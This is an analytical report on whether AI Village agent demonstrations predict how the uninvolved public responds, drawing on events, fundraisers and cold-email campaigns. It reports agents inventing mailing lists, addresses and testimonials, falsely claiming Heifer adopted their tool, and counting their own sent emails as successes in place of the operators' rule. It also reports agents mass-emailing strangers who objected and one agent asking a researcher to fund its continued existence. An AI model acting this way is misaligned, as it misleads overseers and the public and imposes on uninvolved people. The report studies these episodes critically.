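# Do facilitated AI agent demonstrations predict how uninvolved members of the public respond?

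## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as clicking through websites, sending email and editing documents. It can work for hours toward a goal someone gave it. A facilitated demonstration is a public trial in which people with ties to the agent's builders, or to the community around them, help the agent or make up its audience. In public trials and experiments, agents have organised events, raised money for charity and changed people's minds. The question is how well those results predict the responses of people who have no link to the project and never agreed to take part.

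In 2025 that question came up among followers of the AI Village, a demonstration run by a three-person team called Sage under the name AI Digest. Sage gave four agents a computer each, a shared chat and one open-ended goal, and let them work for two hours every weekday while anyone could watch. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village has since grown to 27 agents and eight hours a day. She describes each agent as working in a loop. It receives a prompt containing its goal, the recent chat and its own memory file, then takes a single action. After forty actions, it decides what to write into memory for next time. When viewers can post in the chat, their suggestions therefore become part of the prompt the agent uses to choose its next action.

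### The exchange

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, pitched the idea of the Village to Sage in 2024. In June 2025 he published *My pitch for the AI Village* on the forum LessWrong and pledged $100,000 to the project. One of his arguments was that the Village is more realistic than most benchmarks, which do not let an agent recruit people to help it as it could in real life.

The agents had approached Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, about hosting an event. In a comment on the essay, someone speaking for Lighthaven objected that people from the circles around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), LessWrong and AI safety were sometimes acting as facilitators, and that this undermined the point of the exercise. The commenter wanted to see whether the agents could "successfully cold-email people who aren't… in-the-know or something". Lighthaven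 had turned the agents down, largely because an event there felt more fake than one at a mainstream venue, but also because the deal was not a good one.

A member of the Village's team replied and mostly agreed. The team was already trying out the Village with the viewers' chat switched off. But the team member also argued that sympathetic people do help agents reach their goals, and that an agent that works this out for itself and acts on it shows something about its strategic ability and its grasp of its own situation. They doubted that the agents of the time could do this, and thought it very unlikely that the agents would have written to Lighthaven unless someone in the chat had suggested it.

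Both can be right, because they concern different questions. An agent that finds its own sympathisers has shown a useful skill, but how those sympathisers then treat it is weak evidence of how anyone else would. The skill is also the agent's only if the agent had the idea, and not if, for example, a viewer typed the name of the venue into the chat. The reply's defence of sympathetic help therefore depends on a record of who suggested what, which a bare result such as a booked venue or a full hall does not include.

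### Who counts as uninvolved

Because "in the know" is too vague to classify people, this report relies mainly on two facts about each person: whether they have a tie to the system's builders, its operators or the community that follows it, and whether they agreed to take part before the agent contacted them.

A *connected participant* takes part and has such a tie. A *recruited stranger* has no tie but has agreed, usually for pay, to be in a study. An *uninvolved person* has no tie and had not agreed to anything before the agent arrived. Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, looks like a clear case of an uninvolved person. On 25 December 2025, a Village agent was preparing an unrequested email to thank him for his work. Simon Willison worked out that the agent had got Pike's email address by adding a suffix to the web address of one of Pike's code contributions.

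*Cold outreach* means contact with people who neither asked for it nor know the sender. The agents' request to the venue Lighthaven did not meet the second condition. *Lighthaven DC*, a feasibility study for a second site, explains that the venue belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that also runs LessWrong, the forum where people were debating the agents. Although the request looked like an enquiry from an unknown customer, the recipient knew what the Village was and had views about what would make it a good test.

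A tie is also different from an interest in AI. The commenter acknowledged this, but was unsure where to draw the line and expected agents to succeed first with people who are actively interested in AI, "especially if they're being honest" about what they are. A retired engineer who enjoys chatbots but has never heard of the Village is uninvolved, even if he answers warmly. If only people like him answer, that is a finding about the public, and excluding them to get a more indifferent sample would be a mistake.

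### Four ways a demonstration can mislead

In an agent demonstration, a *helper* is anyone who does part of the task, suggests the next step or removes an obstacle. If an agent succeeds with help, we don't know how it would do alone, just as we don't know how a learner driver would do alone if the instructor braked twice on a safe trip across town. Small interventions are easy to overlook because they take a few seconds and nobody thinks of them as work, but they can determine whether the project goes ahead.

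*Self-selection* would remain even if no one helped the agent. People who visit an agent's event or donate to its fundraiser have chosen to take part, and whatever drew them there (curiosity about AI, affection for the project, a friend on the team) may also influence how they respond. In the same way, most people in a gym will say exercise is pleasant, because those who hated it have stopped coming.

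Expectations can also change results. Suppose a host who has spent the afternoon on a new dish asks her guests, "It's good, isn't it?", and they say yes. Her hopeful question pushed them towards that answer, which is an *experimenter effect*, a change in results caused by the expectations or behaviour of those who run the trial. Her guests also guessed what she wanted to hear and said it, which is a *demand effect*. Psychologists and education researchers have measured such effects in their own trials, but their size for AI agents is mostly a guess.

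Attention is the easiest of the four to overlook because the audience at a demonstration is already attending. A jury has to sit through the closing speech. Most people who heard the same speech on a street corner would stop listening before the second sentence, and studying juries would not reveal that. Many persuasion experiments put people in the jury's position by using an *assigned conversation*, one that participants must hold with the AI as part of the study.

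Strangers who are paid to take part have no ties to the builders, but they still know they are in a study, may guess its purpose, and read the messages because that is their job.

Each of these distortions can also work against the agent, so a facilitated result should not automatically be treated as an upper limit and marked down. A helper can steer the agent toward an approach that fails. An audience of enthusiasts may already agree with it, which leaves no opinions to change. Participants who guess the purpose of a study sometimes resist it, and people who have to listen may resent it. The agents lost Lighthaven as a possible venue because of its tie to the experiment. A venue with no stake would presumably have considered the date and the money; Lighthaven also asked whether its own involvement would spoil the demonstration, and that counted heavily in its refusal.

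In a later comment under his essay, Kokotajlo said he was quite worried that the Village systematically underestimates what AI systems can do. The software that connects the models to their computers may be poor, the models had no training in using it, and the agents interfere with one another. These faults are unrelated to how friendly the humans are, and any of them could hide a skill that the same model would show in a better set-up. A demonstration can therefore make an agent look more capable than it is in one respect and less capable in another, and we can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

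### From the people who answer to everyone contacted

Some simple arithmetic shows where an impressive result can go when an agent leaves the room. Suppose that an agent tries to change people's opinions by writing to them. The average change across all the people it tried to reach, including those who ignored it, is the *effect over everyone contacted* (statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect):

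effect over everyone contacted = share reached × share of those reached who engage × effect among those who engage

"Reached" means that the message got to the person rather than ending up in a spam folder or a dead mailbox. To "engage" is to reply or start a conversation. Multiplying the first two terms gives the *engagement rate*, the share of all people contacted who engage. The last term compares what the people who engaged thought afterwards with what they would have thought if the agent had never written. It does not compare them with the people who stayed silent, who may have been different from the start.

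Now some invented numbers. An agent writes to 10,000 people and reaches 8,000 of them. Of those, 5 per cent engage, which makes 400 conversations and an engagement rate of 4 per cent. Each conversation moves opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Then

0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4

and the average person on the list has moved by less than half a point. In an experiment with assigned conversations, where everybody receives the message and everybody has to talk, the first two terms both equal 1 and the result is the full 10 points. The agent can be equally persuasive in both cases and the answers still differ by a factor of 25. For a fundraiser or an event the same formula holds, with extra dollars or extra visitors in place of points.

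The formula treats people who do not engage as unaffected, which is often doubtful. Somebody can read an email, find it irritating and delete it. In the example, 7,600 people received the message and did not answer. If it put each of them off by half a point, the average would fall by 0.38, cancelling nearly all of the 0.4. The effect could also be positive, since a reader might be slightly persuaded and never write back. To allow for either effect, one adds another term to the sum, the share of people who were reached but did not engage multiplied by the average effect on them. Estimating that effect requires asking these people, because they rarely volunteer what they thought.

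A second difficulty is that the last term of the formula must be the effect among people who chose to talk. The 10 points from an experiment with assigned conversations are an average over people who had to talk, so multiplying them by an engagement rate from an email campaign could give the wrong result. The people who answer a stranger's message may be those who already agree with it and have little room to move. If they shift by only 2 points, the result falls from 0.4 to 0.08. They may instead be undecided people who were glad that somebody wrote, and if they shift by 15 points, the result rises to 0.6. The experiment doesn't show which is the case.

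A demonstration with a ready audience also leaves out much of the task. To raise the formula's first two terms, an agent has to find the right addresses, get past filters and write an opening that a busy person does not delete. An agent may converse well but be bad at all three.

### What a success is evidence for

People who argue over a demonstration often have different claims in mind. The most modest claim is that the agent can do the task at all. One success is enough to show this, even if people helped the agent, as long as they did not supply the part in dispute. This claim may be the one that matters to someone who worries about what agents might soon be capable of, and a friendly audience does not undermine it.

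Showing that the agent can do the task *unaided* also requires a record of every human contribution and a result that would have come about without them. Switching off the viewers' chat, as the Village team was trying, helps but does not rule out other kinds of help, such as a sympathetic reader who answers an email and then quietly takes over the organising. One unaided success shows that the agent sometimes manages alone. Measuring how often it does so requires repeated attempts, and Kozobarich calls the Village a field site, with no controls and no formal benchmarks.

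A claim that the public will respond at a given rate is of a different kind, since it concerns other people as well as the agent. A success alone is little evidence for it. For example, 23 people came to an event that the agents held in San Francisco in June 2025, but calculating a response rate would also require knowing how many people the invitation reached. Calculating a rate for the public would further require knowing how many of the guests were connected participants. The Village has not been well placed to supply such a figure lately, because its agents had rules against cold-contacting people during a later fundraiser, as Kozobarich reports.

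If an agent has willing helpers and a warm audience and still cannot fill a room, that failure is stronger evidence of how it would do with strangers than a full room would have been. This holds only if the failure came from the agent's judgement and not from the clumsy software that worried Kokotajlo.

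## Events and fundraisers run by AI agents with human helpers

The story reading that drew 23 people to a San Francisco park in June 2025 is unusually well documented. The operators wrote a recap and gave a long interview, and the woman who hosted the evening published her own account, so readers can work out who did what. The agents on the team by then were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google.

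A Claude model writes the summaries on the timeline page AI Digest keeps for each goal, and AI Digest warns readers that these summaries might contain inaccuracies. The page for this event, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), seems to contain at least one. Claude wrote that the audience voted at the second fork in the story to trust a character called Maya, but the host wrote that they voted to give up and join the authorities.

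### A story reading in Dolores Park, June 2025

According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the operators let the agents choose their goal, and the agents wanted to write an interactive story. The operators hinted that this was a modest ambition for a team of leading models. The agents then added an event for 100 people, an idea suggested on Twitter. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that soon left the team, wrote the whole story in the chat, and Sonnet turned it into slides. The writing went smoothly, but the agents had trouble with the venue.

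o3 began the search with a budget it had made up. Adam Binksmith, who founded AI Digest, remembered the figure as $2,000 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview. Over 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues: one from o3, three from Sonnet and four from Opus. Sonnet negotiated with one venue until it learned that the price was $7,500. The agents then looked for free rooms, and Opus proposed a public library in Oakland, which did not answer. Opus decided that they would have to telephone, but the agents had no voices, so Sonnet emailed the operators to ask them to call. Ten minutes later a visitor in the chat offered to do it, then noticed that the agents could make the booking online. They never got the room.

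Binksmith said in the interview that real venues did not reply, but one quoted a price and Lighthaven turned the agents down. Contacting venues was the part of the project closest to cold outreach, and it did not get the agents a venue. It is a poor test of how venues treat an AI, because the agents had no money to offer. The agents also gave themselves human names after a chat visitor suggested that people took emails signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" for spam. o3, for example, became Olivia Zhao. Any venue contacted under one of these names would have been responding to what looked like a person.

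o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. For four days all four agents tried to recover the contents, while several humans told them that the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the operators' help desk. Sonnet's version included three venue contacts, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets.

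The agents had no list of ordinary San Franciscans to invite to the event. They had Sonnet's Twitter account, with a little over 400 followers by the end of the project, and the Village's own chat. Both mostly reached people who were already watching the agents.

Binksmith, an operator, ended the venue search. He said he stepped in because the agents had spent around 14 days on the problem and were going round in circles. By Claude's account, he told them eight days before the event to pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park. That was a sensible choice, but it was Binksmith who made the decision that saved the project, which was to stop looking for a room. Nobody knows whether the agents would have made that decision themselves in time.

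Sonnet then made a sign-up form and began to advertise. The form didn't work, and Sonnet fixed it after a human pointed this out. According to Claude's summary, the agents also kept sharing broken links because they retyped them from memory, until chat visitors taught them to copy and paste. The same summary reports eight sign-ups with two days to go.

The operators also told the agents that they would supply a person to livestream the event, but that the agents had to find someone to run it on site. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both said yes, but Sonnet got a volunteer first by tweeting the same request. By contrast, eight emails to venues brought no room. An evening's help is a smaller favour than a hall and the numbers are tiny, so this comparison can't measure how much the choice of recipient mattered. It is consistent, though, with the agents' success depending on whom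 they asked.

### The host and her guests

The volunteer was Larissa Schiavo, who had spent much of that year working with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. She had also helped with its welfare evaluation of Claude Opus 4, one of the agents now looking for a host. Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she was only vaguely aware of the Village and first heard of the event from the tweet on 17 June, the day before it took place. Nobody on the operators' side recruited her, but she was a connected participant because she worked in the community that follows such projects. She also became a helper when she agreed to host.

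She said she agreed because she was curious, liked to tinker with AI, had the evening free and didn't mind speaking in public. She also had a hunch that it would be good to have examples of people responding kindly and in earnest to a harmless request from an AI. She thought helping might benefit the agents themselves, but she was far from certain and did not do it for that reason.

The woman who said yes to the agents expected many other people to ignore the request as spam, balk at the public speaking, or promise to come and then not turn up. She therefore considered her own answer unusual.

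Schiavo also did far more than read aloud. Sonnet replied to her offer within 15 minutes with a place, a time and a forecast of 20 to 25 guests. She then sent three emails without getting the guide she had asked for, not realising that the agents had gone offline for the day. A less determined volunteer might have stayed at home, but Schiavo decided to go anyway. She received the slides at 6.08 on the evening of the event, 22 minutes before she was due in the park. She brought a satellite internet connection because phone coverage there is bad, and used her earphones as a microphone for the stream. When one branch of the story led to a section that made no sense, she reported it in the chat, and the agents corrected the slides while the audience waited.

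AI Digest counted 23 people, while Schiavo wrote "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. More importantly, she said they were "mostly people I knew": one of her bosses at Eleos, her fiancé and others interested in AI safety. One guest said they had flown in from Austin, Texas, for it. The person running the livestream was a friend of the developers.

Some of these guests may have come because of Schiavo, and others because the same circle follows the Village. If Claude's figure of eight sign-ups is right, the event gained most of its audience in the last two days, which is when she joined, but people often decide late whether to go to a free hour-long event in a park. Either way, the turnout is weak evidence of how people outside that circle respond. The only people that evening who clearly had no link to the project were members of a running group. They wandered over with leftover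 cheese pizza while the agents were failing to order one, and were not responding to anything an agent had done.

The evening looks better as a test of the agents' ability. They wrote the story, set a date, advertised, found a host and repaired their slides in front of an audience. But Binksmith noted that the guests saw mainly the parts that had worked, and none of the weeks of dead ends. Anyone who judged the agents by what they saw in the park would have overestimated them, even with a complete list of who had helped.

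### A venue, a budget and a week of help, June 2026

A year later the operators asked for another event, on much more generous terms. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reproduces their opening message, which gave the agents a week of Schiavo's time and $1,000 for her to spend at their request. She could object to their plans or propose alternatives. The agents were now newer models, initially Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. The account of what followed and the table's sign-up figures for both years come from a summary by Claude.

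| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agents chose it, with ideas from the operators and Twitter | The operators set it |
| Preparation | About five weeks | Five days |
| Venue | o3 picked a park after an operator ended the search | Schiavo offered two halls, the agents picked one and she signed the contract |
| Money | None | $1,000 from the operators |
| Publicity | Sonnet's tweets and the Village chat | An online invitation page and AI Digest's newsletter |
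| People helping on site | Schiavo and a livestreamer | Schiavo and two of her friends |
| Sign-ups | 8, two days before | More than 70 |
| Guests | 23 | 15 |

Finding a venue took two weeks in 2025 but only an afternoon in 2026, because Schiavo, an experienced local organiser, brought the agents a choice of two halls. She also did the shopping, made images for the publicity, got the posters printed when her own printer broke and tested the equipment in the room. During the show she had to call on agents that had gone silent. The agents planned the programme, wrote the printed material and built a web page where guests could post their creations to a wall. Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street number in the venue's address before it reached the flyers.

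People seem to have heard about the event through AI Digest's newsletter, which went out on the first night. By the next day, 37 people had said they were coming. The newsletter's subscribers had chosen to read about AI agents, so this was again a friendly audience. There is no record of how many of the 15 guests knew Schiavo or the operators. At least one guest was critical, though. Toshi complained of the evening's "generic AI creativity lab" feel and pushed the agents to explain it.

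Help alone did not determine turnout, or the second event would have been larger. Five days' notice and the lost novelty of an AI-run party may each explain part of the shortfall. Whatever the cause, only about one in five of those who signed up came, though they had been interested enough to answer an invitation from AI agents. Using sign-ups to estimate enthusiasm would therefore have overstated it nearly fivefold, even without counting people who had no prior involvement.

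Poor software is a less likely explanation for the agents' shortcomings than it was in 2025. Kokotajlo worried that year that the Village's set-up was hiding what the models could do. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* reports that the team later added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which ran in software based on Anthropic's own coding tool. Over four months, the team noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies.

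Earlier in 2026, the agents had tried something similar without an assigned organiser, when the operators asked them to get a public park cleaned. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a summary written by Claude, nobody answered the agents' formal requests for human helpers. The agents got ten sign-ups for a park in New York and three for one in San Francisco, and postponed the San Francisco clean-up. An outsider who called herself Alice helped considerably by spreading the word on Tumblr and arranging to bring a group of her own. One person who signed up for San Francisco said that the agents' article on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention.

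Of the people in these projects, Alice is the most relevant to how strangers respond, because she appears to have had no prior tie to the Village. She found the agents' work and liked it, but she wrote that it felt like what she had "always wanted AI to be", which makes her an unusually sympathetic member of the public. Once she was doing the publicity, people who signed up were partly responding to her.

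### Two fundraisers a year apart

The Village's first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. AI Village's *Season 1 Recap* reports a total of $1,984, with $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release, answered questions from the public and posted on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members were already among the Village's followers.

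By design, viewers could write to the agents throughout. In the first week, Binksmith asked in *Introducing the AI Village* whether viewers would help or hinder the agents, and they did both. A human had to tell Sonnet that it had made up the email address to which it wanted to send a thank-you note. According to Claude's summary for AI Digest, agents also repeatedly typed the subject of an email into the recipient box, and humans kept stepping in. Other viewers asked for a game of Wordle, a four-day itinerary for Warsaw or a maths lesson in Spanish, and the agents obliged. The operators had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned, and they urged the agents to stop writing so many documents.

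On 2 April 2026, the Village's first anniversary, the operators set the same goal. They tried to make the two campaigns comparable by giving the task to only a few leading models, since the original team was small, and running them for a similar number of hours. This time only agents could write in the chat. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders and raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier sum.

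Tekofsky (2026), a member of the team, attributes the lower total to waning interest in *More capable AI, less money raised*. She writes that viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025, and that people were less excited to follow along in 2026. She thinks this was partly because the chat was closed, so viewers could no longer join in, tease the agents and help them. She also thinks the novelty had worn off, because by then people were using AI agents at work.

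This is an insider's judgement, without a list of donors and their ties to support it, but it is believable. It also goes against the team's interest, because it makes their first success look less like the result of persuasion. The small numbers in the second campaign are consistent with it too. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), a summary by Claude, reports 17 donors, which makes the average gift $30. One of them had earlier helped an agent verify its account on a social network for AIs. With so few donors, a few loyal viewers more or less could change the total substantially.

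### Why the missing helpers do not explain the gap

The total raised was three-quarters lower with the chat closed, but closing it both removed people who were helping with the work and gave viewers less reason to care about the outcome. Donations could therefore have fallen even if the work had improved. The viewers of 2025 were helpers, audience and donors together, so the fall in donations does not show which of those roles mattered most.

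The agents still had human help in 2026. By Claude's account, a supporter called Minuteandone regularly advised them. GPT-5.4 had assumed that it couldn't open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it otherwise. Minuteandone also spotted broken links, suggested that the agents build a game, and objected that a page which generated thank-you letters was misleading because the letters didn't come from the agents. The agents acted on these comments. The operators were still steering the agents too, and Tekofsky urged them to be more creative when posting links brought in little. Her remark that the closed chat now reveals "their fully autonomous capabilities" therefore needs qualification.

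Several other conditions had changed as well:

- **The models.** The 2026 agents were much more capable, and they produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. On its own this should have raised the total.
- **The audience on Twitter.** In 2025 Sonnet's account had hundreds of followers. In 2026 GPT-5.4 struggled to reach ten.
- **The target of the publicity.** The agents had just spent a week talking to AIs outside the Village, and they aimed most of their appeals at other AIs. On a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.
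- **Permission to write to people.** After earlier trouble with emails to strangers, the operators required the agents to ask for approval before contacting anyone who had not written first. They approved a message only if it offered substantial value to its recipient, a test that a plain request for money would struggle to pass.
- **The use of time.** As Kozobarich observed, the agents worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI. Kozobarich found that they put more work into ways for donors to check the donation links than into reaching any donors.
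- **The score to beat.** By Claude's account, the agents believed for the first twelve days that the previous year's total was $232, the amount on a single donation page. They were celebrating having passed it when Binksmith corrected them, with $300 in hand and ten days left.

All but the first of these could have lowered the total even if people helped as much as before. The Twitter figures alone would make a large difference if followers in 2026 were no more generous than followers in 2025.

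Only one campaign ran under each set of conditions, so it is impossible to tell how much each of these causes contributed to the loss of $1,474. It is even unclear whether the helpers increased or reduced donations. In 2025, viewers helped the agents when they got stuck but also sent them off to play games, and nobody has measured whether the viewers saved more hours than they wasted. The agents might have raised more that year with a quieter chat and the same number of viewers.

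The two totals do not measure generosity among strangers either. In the first campaign, most of the money came from viewers. In the second, according to Claude's summary, donations depended heavily on individual people who happened to find the campaign, and at least some of the publicity again went to places where readers were more likely than most to have heard of the Village. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced itself on the effective altruism movement's forum as one of the Village's agents and asked readers to donate.

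### The case for a messy demonstration

Tekofsky does not think that the AI of 2025 was better at fundraising, and she describes the Village as closer to anthropology than to a laboratory experiment. Its purpose is to watch what agents do over a long time in the real world, where they meet unplanned obstacles. Binksmith says that when the chat was open, the early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed "hand-holding to get anywhere", which viewers provided. Once the models could act for themselves, the team closed the chat to be confident that the agents' strategies were their own. Binksmith qualifies this to "probably" their own, because people still email the agents advice.

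This is a good defence of the project. If the operators had left the first agents stuck on a form for two months, viewers would have learned little about what came next. With help, they could see that Sonnet could sustain a public campaign for weeks, that four agents could believe for days in a list one of them had made up, and that an agent could fix a story in front of its audience. These findings about agents hold regardless of who the guests were. They don't establish how the public would respond, because the help and money came largely from people who had chosen to watch AI agents.

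Better record-keeping would not have removed another limit, the fundraiser's novelty. Tekofsky points out that the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened and that the world has changed since. Some of the $1,984 presumably came from people who enjoyed being part of a first. Later agents, however capable, cannot raise money for that reason again, and a stranger who had never heard of the Village did not have that reason to give.

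## Emails from the same agents to strangers

Most of the people who gave money to the Village's agents or came to their events had chosen to follow them. In late 2025, the agents twice sent bulk emails to people who had not. These emails are the closest thing to a test of how strangers respond to the same system, because the agents chose the recipients themselves and nobody introduced the agents to them.

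### About 300 emails and a few dozen readers

That autumn the operators asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether someone is eligible for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. For another goal, the agents copied Connections, a New York Times word puzzle, and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about their version. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails within two weeks. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a human.

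Heifer International was the only charity that answered. Two of its representatives replied, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the agents down.

The reply rate should be calculated from the emails that were delivered, because no stranger saw the ones sent to invented addresses. If the "few dozen" emails that arrived numbered 36, for example, two replies would be a rate of 5.6 per cent, about eight times the 0.7 per cent found by dividing by all 300. The failed addresses are evidence about whether the agents could find people to write to. On the same assumption, they did so 12 per cent of the time.

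The corrected rate is still rough because the few dozen delivered emails include those to journalists, and Tekofsky does not say how many went to journalists or whether any of them replied. If half of the 36 went to charities, the charities' reply rate was 11 per cent. Both replies came from one organisation and were refusals, so the agents' success rate with charities was zero regardless of how many emails charities received.

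In November 2025 the operators wrote that the agents "sent" about 300 emails, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. They have since corrected the wording to "attempted to send".

Agents can fail to reach people because they invent email addresses or because platforms ban them. LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter all banned Gemini 2.5 Pro when the agents needed strangers to fill in a survey, according to AI Digest's *Research Robots*.

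The emails also contained false claims, which makes them a poor test of how charities treat an AI with something useful to offer. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer must have reviewed the tool in order to decline it, and told the other agents that the charity had "validated" it. The agents exaggerated this claim more from email to email. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 had a note of the refusal in its memory, next to Sonnet's claim, but still told people that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. In emails about the puzzle, Haiku claimed that major healthcare organisations were using it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers. Tekofsky noticed that the agents usually started making false claims after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails and made none.

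A charity worker who ignored one of these emails may have done so because it came from an AI, made an implausible claim or offered a tool they didn't need. The false endorsement could also have helped the agents with anyone who believed it. A visitor who relied on the agents' own reports would have counted Heifer as a supporter, which is a good reason to ask to see the recipient's reply whenever an agent reports a success.

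### A week of kindness

On 22 December 2025, Binksmith gave ten agents a new goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the person appreciated it. This was a good rule for a test on strangers because it let the recipient decide whether the act counted.

The agents soon replaced it with an easier one. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes how the agents kept elaborate spreadsheets and checked that each thank-you email was in the "Sent" folder. On the first day, Haiku sent 24 emails and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. By Christmas Day, the agents claimed 157 acts of kindness.

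The agents received one confirmed positive response, from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, who wrote back warmly about her chair-caning business. The score under the operators' rule was therefore 1. At least two other people had replied to emails from another agent, DeepSeek. Isaac Druin sent detailed feedback, and Binksmith wrote about a technical limitation. Any calculation of how often strangers reply would have to exclude Binksmith.

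The 157 is also an unreliable denominator. The same summary mentions hundreds of emails. It also quotes an agent announcing that all nine of its teammates had been thanked, so some of the "acts" may have been messages to other AIs. Nobody has published a count of the emails that people received.

At least three recipients objected. Dan Abramov, a programmer known for his work on the React library, told the agents that spamming people was not kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this with the whole Village. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, wrote "Stop." Rob Pike posted the email Opus 4.5 had sent him, cursed the people responsible, and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

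The email to Pike was courteous and mentioned several things he had built. He objected to the AI industry's effects on the planet and society, and to being thanked for simple software by one of its machines. Better writing would probably not have changed his reaction, because people with these objections care more about who sent a message than what it says.

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Some of them began preparing contributions to open-source software instead, and about half an hour later he ruled those out too. The agents stopped both times. They probably received the order before they read the complaints, so the complaints are probably not why they stopped. One agent wrote that the complaints validated "Adam's new policy", which suggests that it already knew of the ban when it read them. The recorded times conflict, however.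 AI Digest's summary puts van Rossum's complaint at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but the log that Willison recovered shows Opus emailing him at about 18:28.

With cold emails forbidden, the agents built a web form where people could ask for help. Anyone who used the form would have been a volunteer, so it could not have shown how uninvolved people respond. By the April 2026 fundraiser, the operators were allowing agents to contact strangers again, but only after an operator had approved the message.

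### What the silence could mean

One warm reply and three complaints are not enough to establish that strangers dislike hearing from AI agents. Most recipients did not respond, and the operators did not choose recipients at random or send similar notes written by a person for comparison. One recipient, Linux creator Linus Torvalds, might well ignore a thank-you note from a human stranger on Christmas Eve. Abramov's complaint about spam would also apply to a human who sent so many notes.

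The agents tended to email famous people, which makes the sample even less representative. Besides Torvalds, they wrote to Anders Hejlsberg, who designed several programming languages, and to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton. Such people get far more mail than most, and when one of them is annoyed, many others hear about it. Programmers were discussing Pike's post on two forums by the next day. A teacher who was just as angry might have deleted the email and told nobody. Claude Sonnet also wrote to 14 craft bloggers, who are probably closer to the general public, and there is no record of a complaint from any of them. Blake, the one person known to have been pleased, wasn't famous either. One reply is far too little to show that ordinary people are more welcoming, but it is a reason not to treat Pike's reaction as typical.

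Some of the emails discouraged replies. GPT-5.2 thanked the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research skills, and told its staff in both the subject line and the text that they didn't need to reply. The email to Pike ended with a notice that conversations with the system are published online by default. A recipient could have enjoyed either message and still had a good reason not to reply.

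A copy in the "Sent" folder doesn't prove that an email reached anyone, although spam filters may be catching less of this kind of mail than they used to. *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too* (Heer, 2026) quotes and agrees with the blogger Paul Kafasis, who complained in November 2026 that AI-written messages tailored to the recipient were overwhelming his spam filters. If that is common, silence now more often means that someone saw the message and chose not to answer. But two bloggers' experience can't show how common it is, and it dates from almost a year after the kindness emails.

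Asking the silent recipients what they thought would have meant sending them a second unrequested email.

### Agents that write to people who study AI minds

In 2026 other people's agents began writing to researchers who study whether AI could be conscious. The original newspaper report is a New York Times article, *Study A.I. Consciousness? The Bots Would Like a Word With You*, as APS's *Members in the Media*, a press list kept by the Association for Psychological Science, gives its title. Infobae's *¿Estudias la conciencia en la IA?* (2026) is a Spanish version of the article, and it describes emails to three researchers:

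- **Henry Shevlin**, a philosopher now at Google DeepMind, heard from an agent that had read his paper on how to think about AI minds.
- **Cameron Berg**, who runs a non-profit that studies AI consciousness, got an offer of help with his research from "Isabella Cognita".
- **Toby Ord**, a philosopher who works on AI and philanthropy, got a request to help pay for an agent's continued existence, and worried that it was a scam.

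These researchers were apparently uninvolved, but the agents had approached them because of their work. Their answers therefore show how people who study AI minds respond, not how the public does.

Shevlin was struck by the email he received and posted it online, saying it would have seemed like science fiction a couple of years earlier. In a November 2026 post, reproduced in NDTV's *Why Google, Other Tech Giants Are Taking AI 'Feelings' Seriously* (2026), he wrote that such emails had amazed the public but left his colleagues in AI unfazed. This is only his impression, but it suggests that people who work on AI may be poor guides to how others will react.

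It is also unclear how far the agents chose these recipients themselves. When Shevlin's email first drew attention, Futurism's *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* cautioned that a human might have asked for it. The New York Times traced the email to Alexander Yue, a Stanford student who had given an agent internet access, an email service and a credit card. He had told the agent it was totally autonomous and had to decide for itself what to do. Yue suspects this wording steered it towards what people have written about autonomy, and so towards questions about its own existence. Berg acknowledged that a mischievous human could have written the email he received. The record of who suggested what is therefore as important here as it was for the Village's request to Lighthaven.

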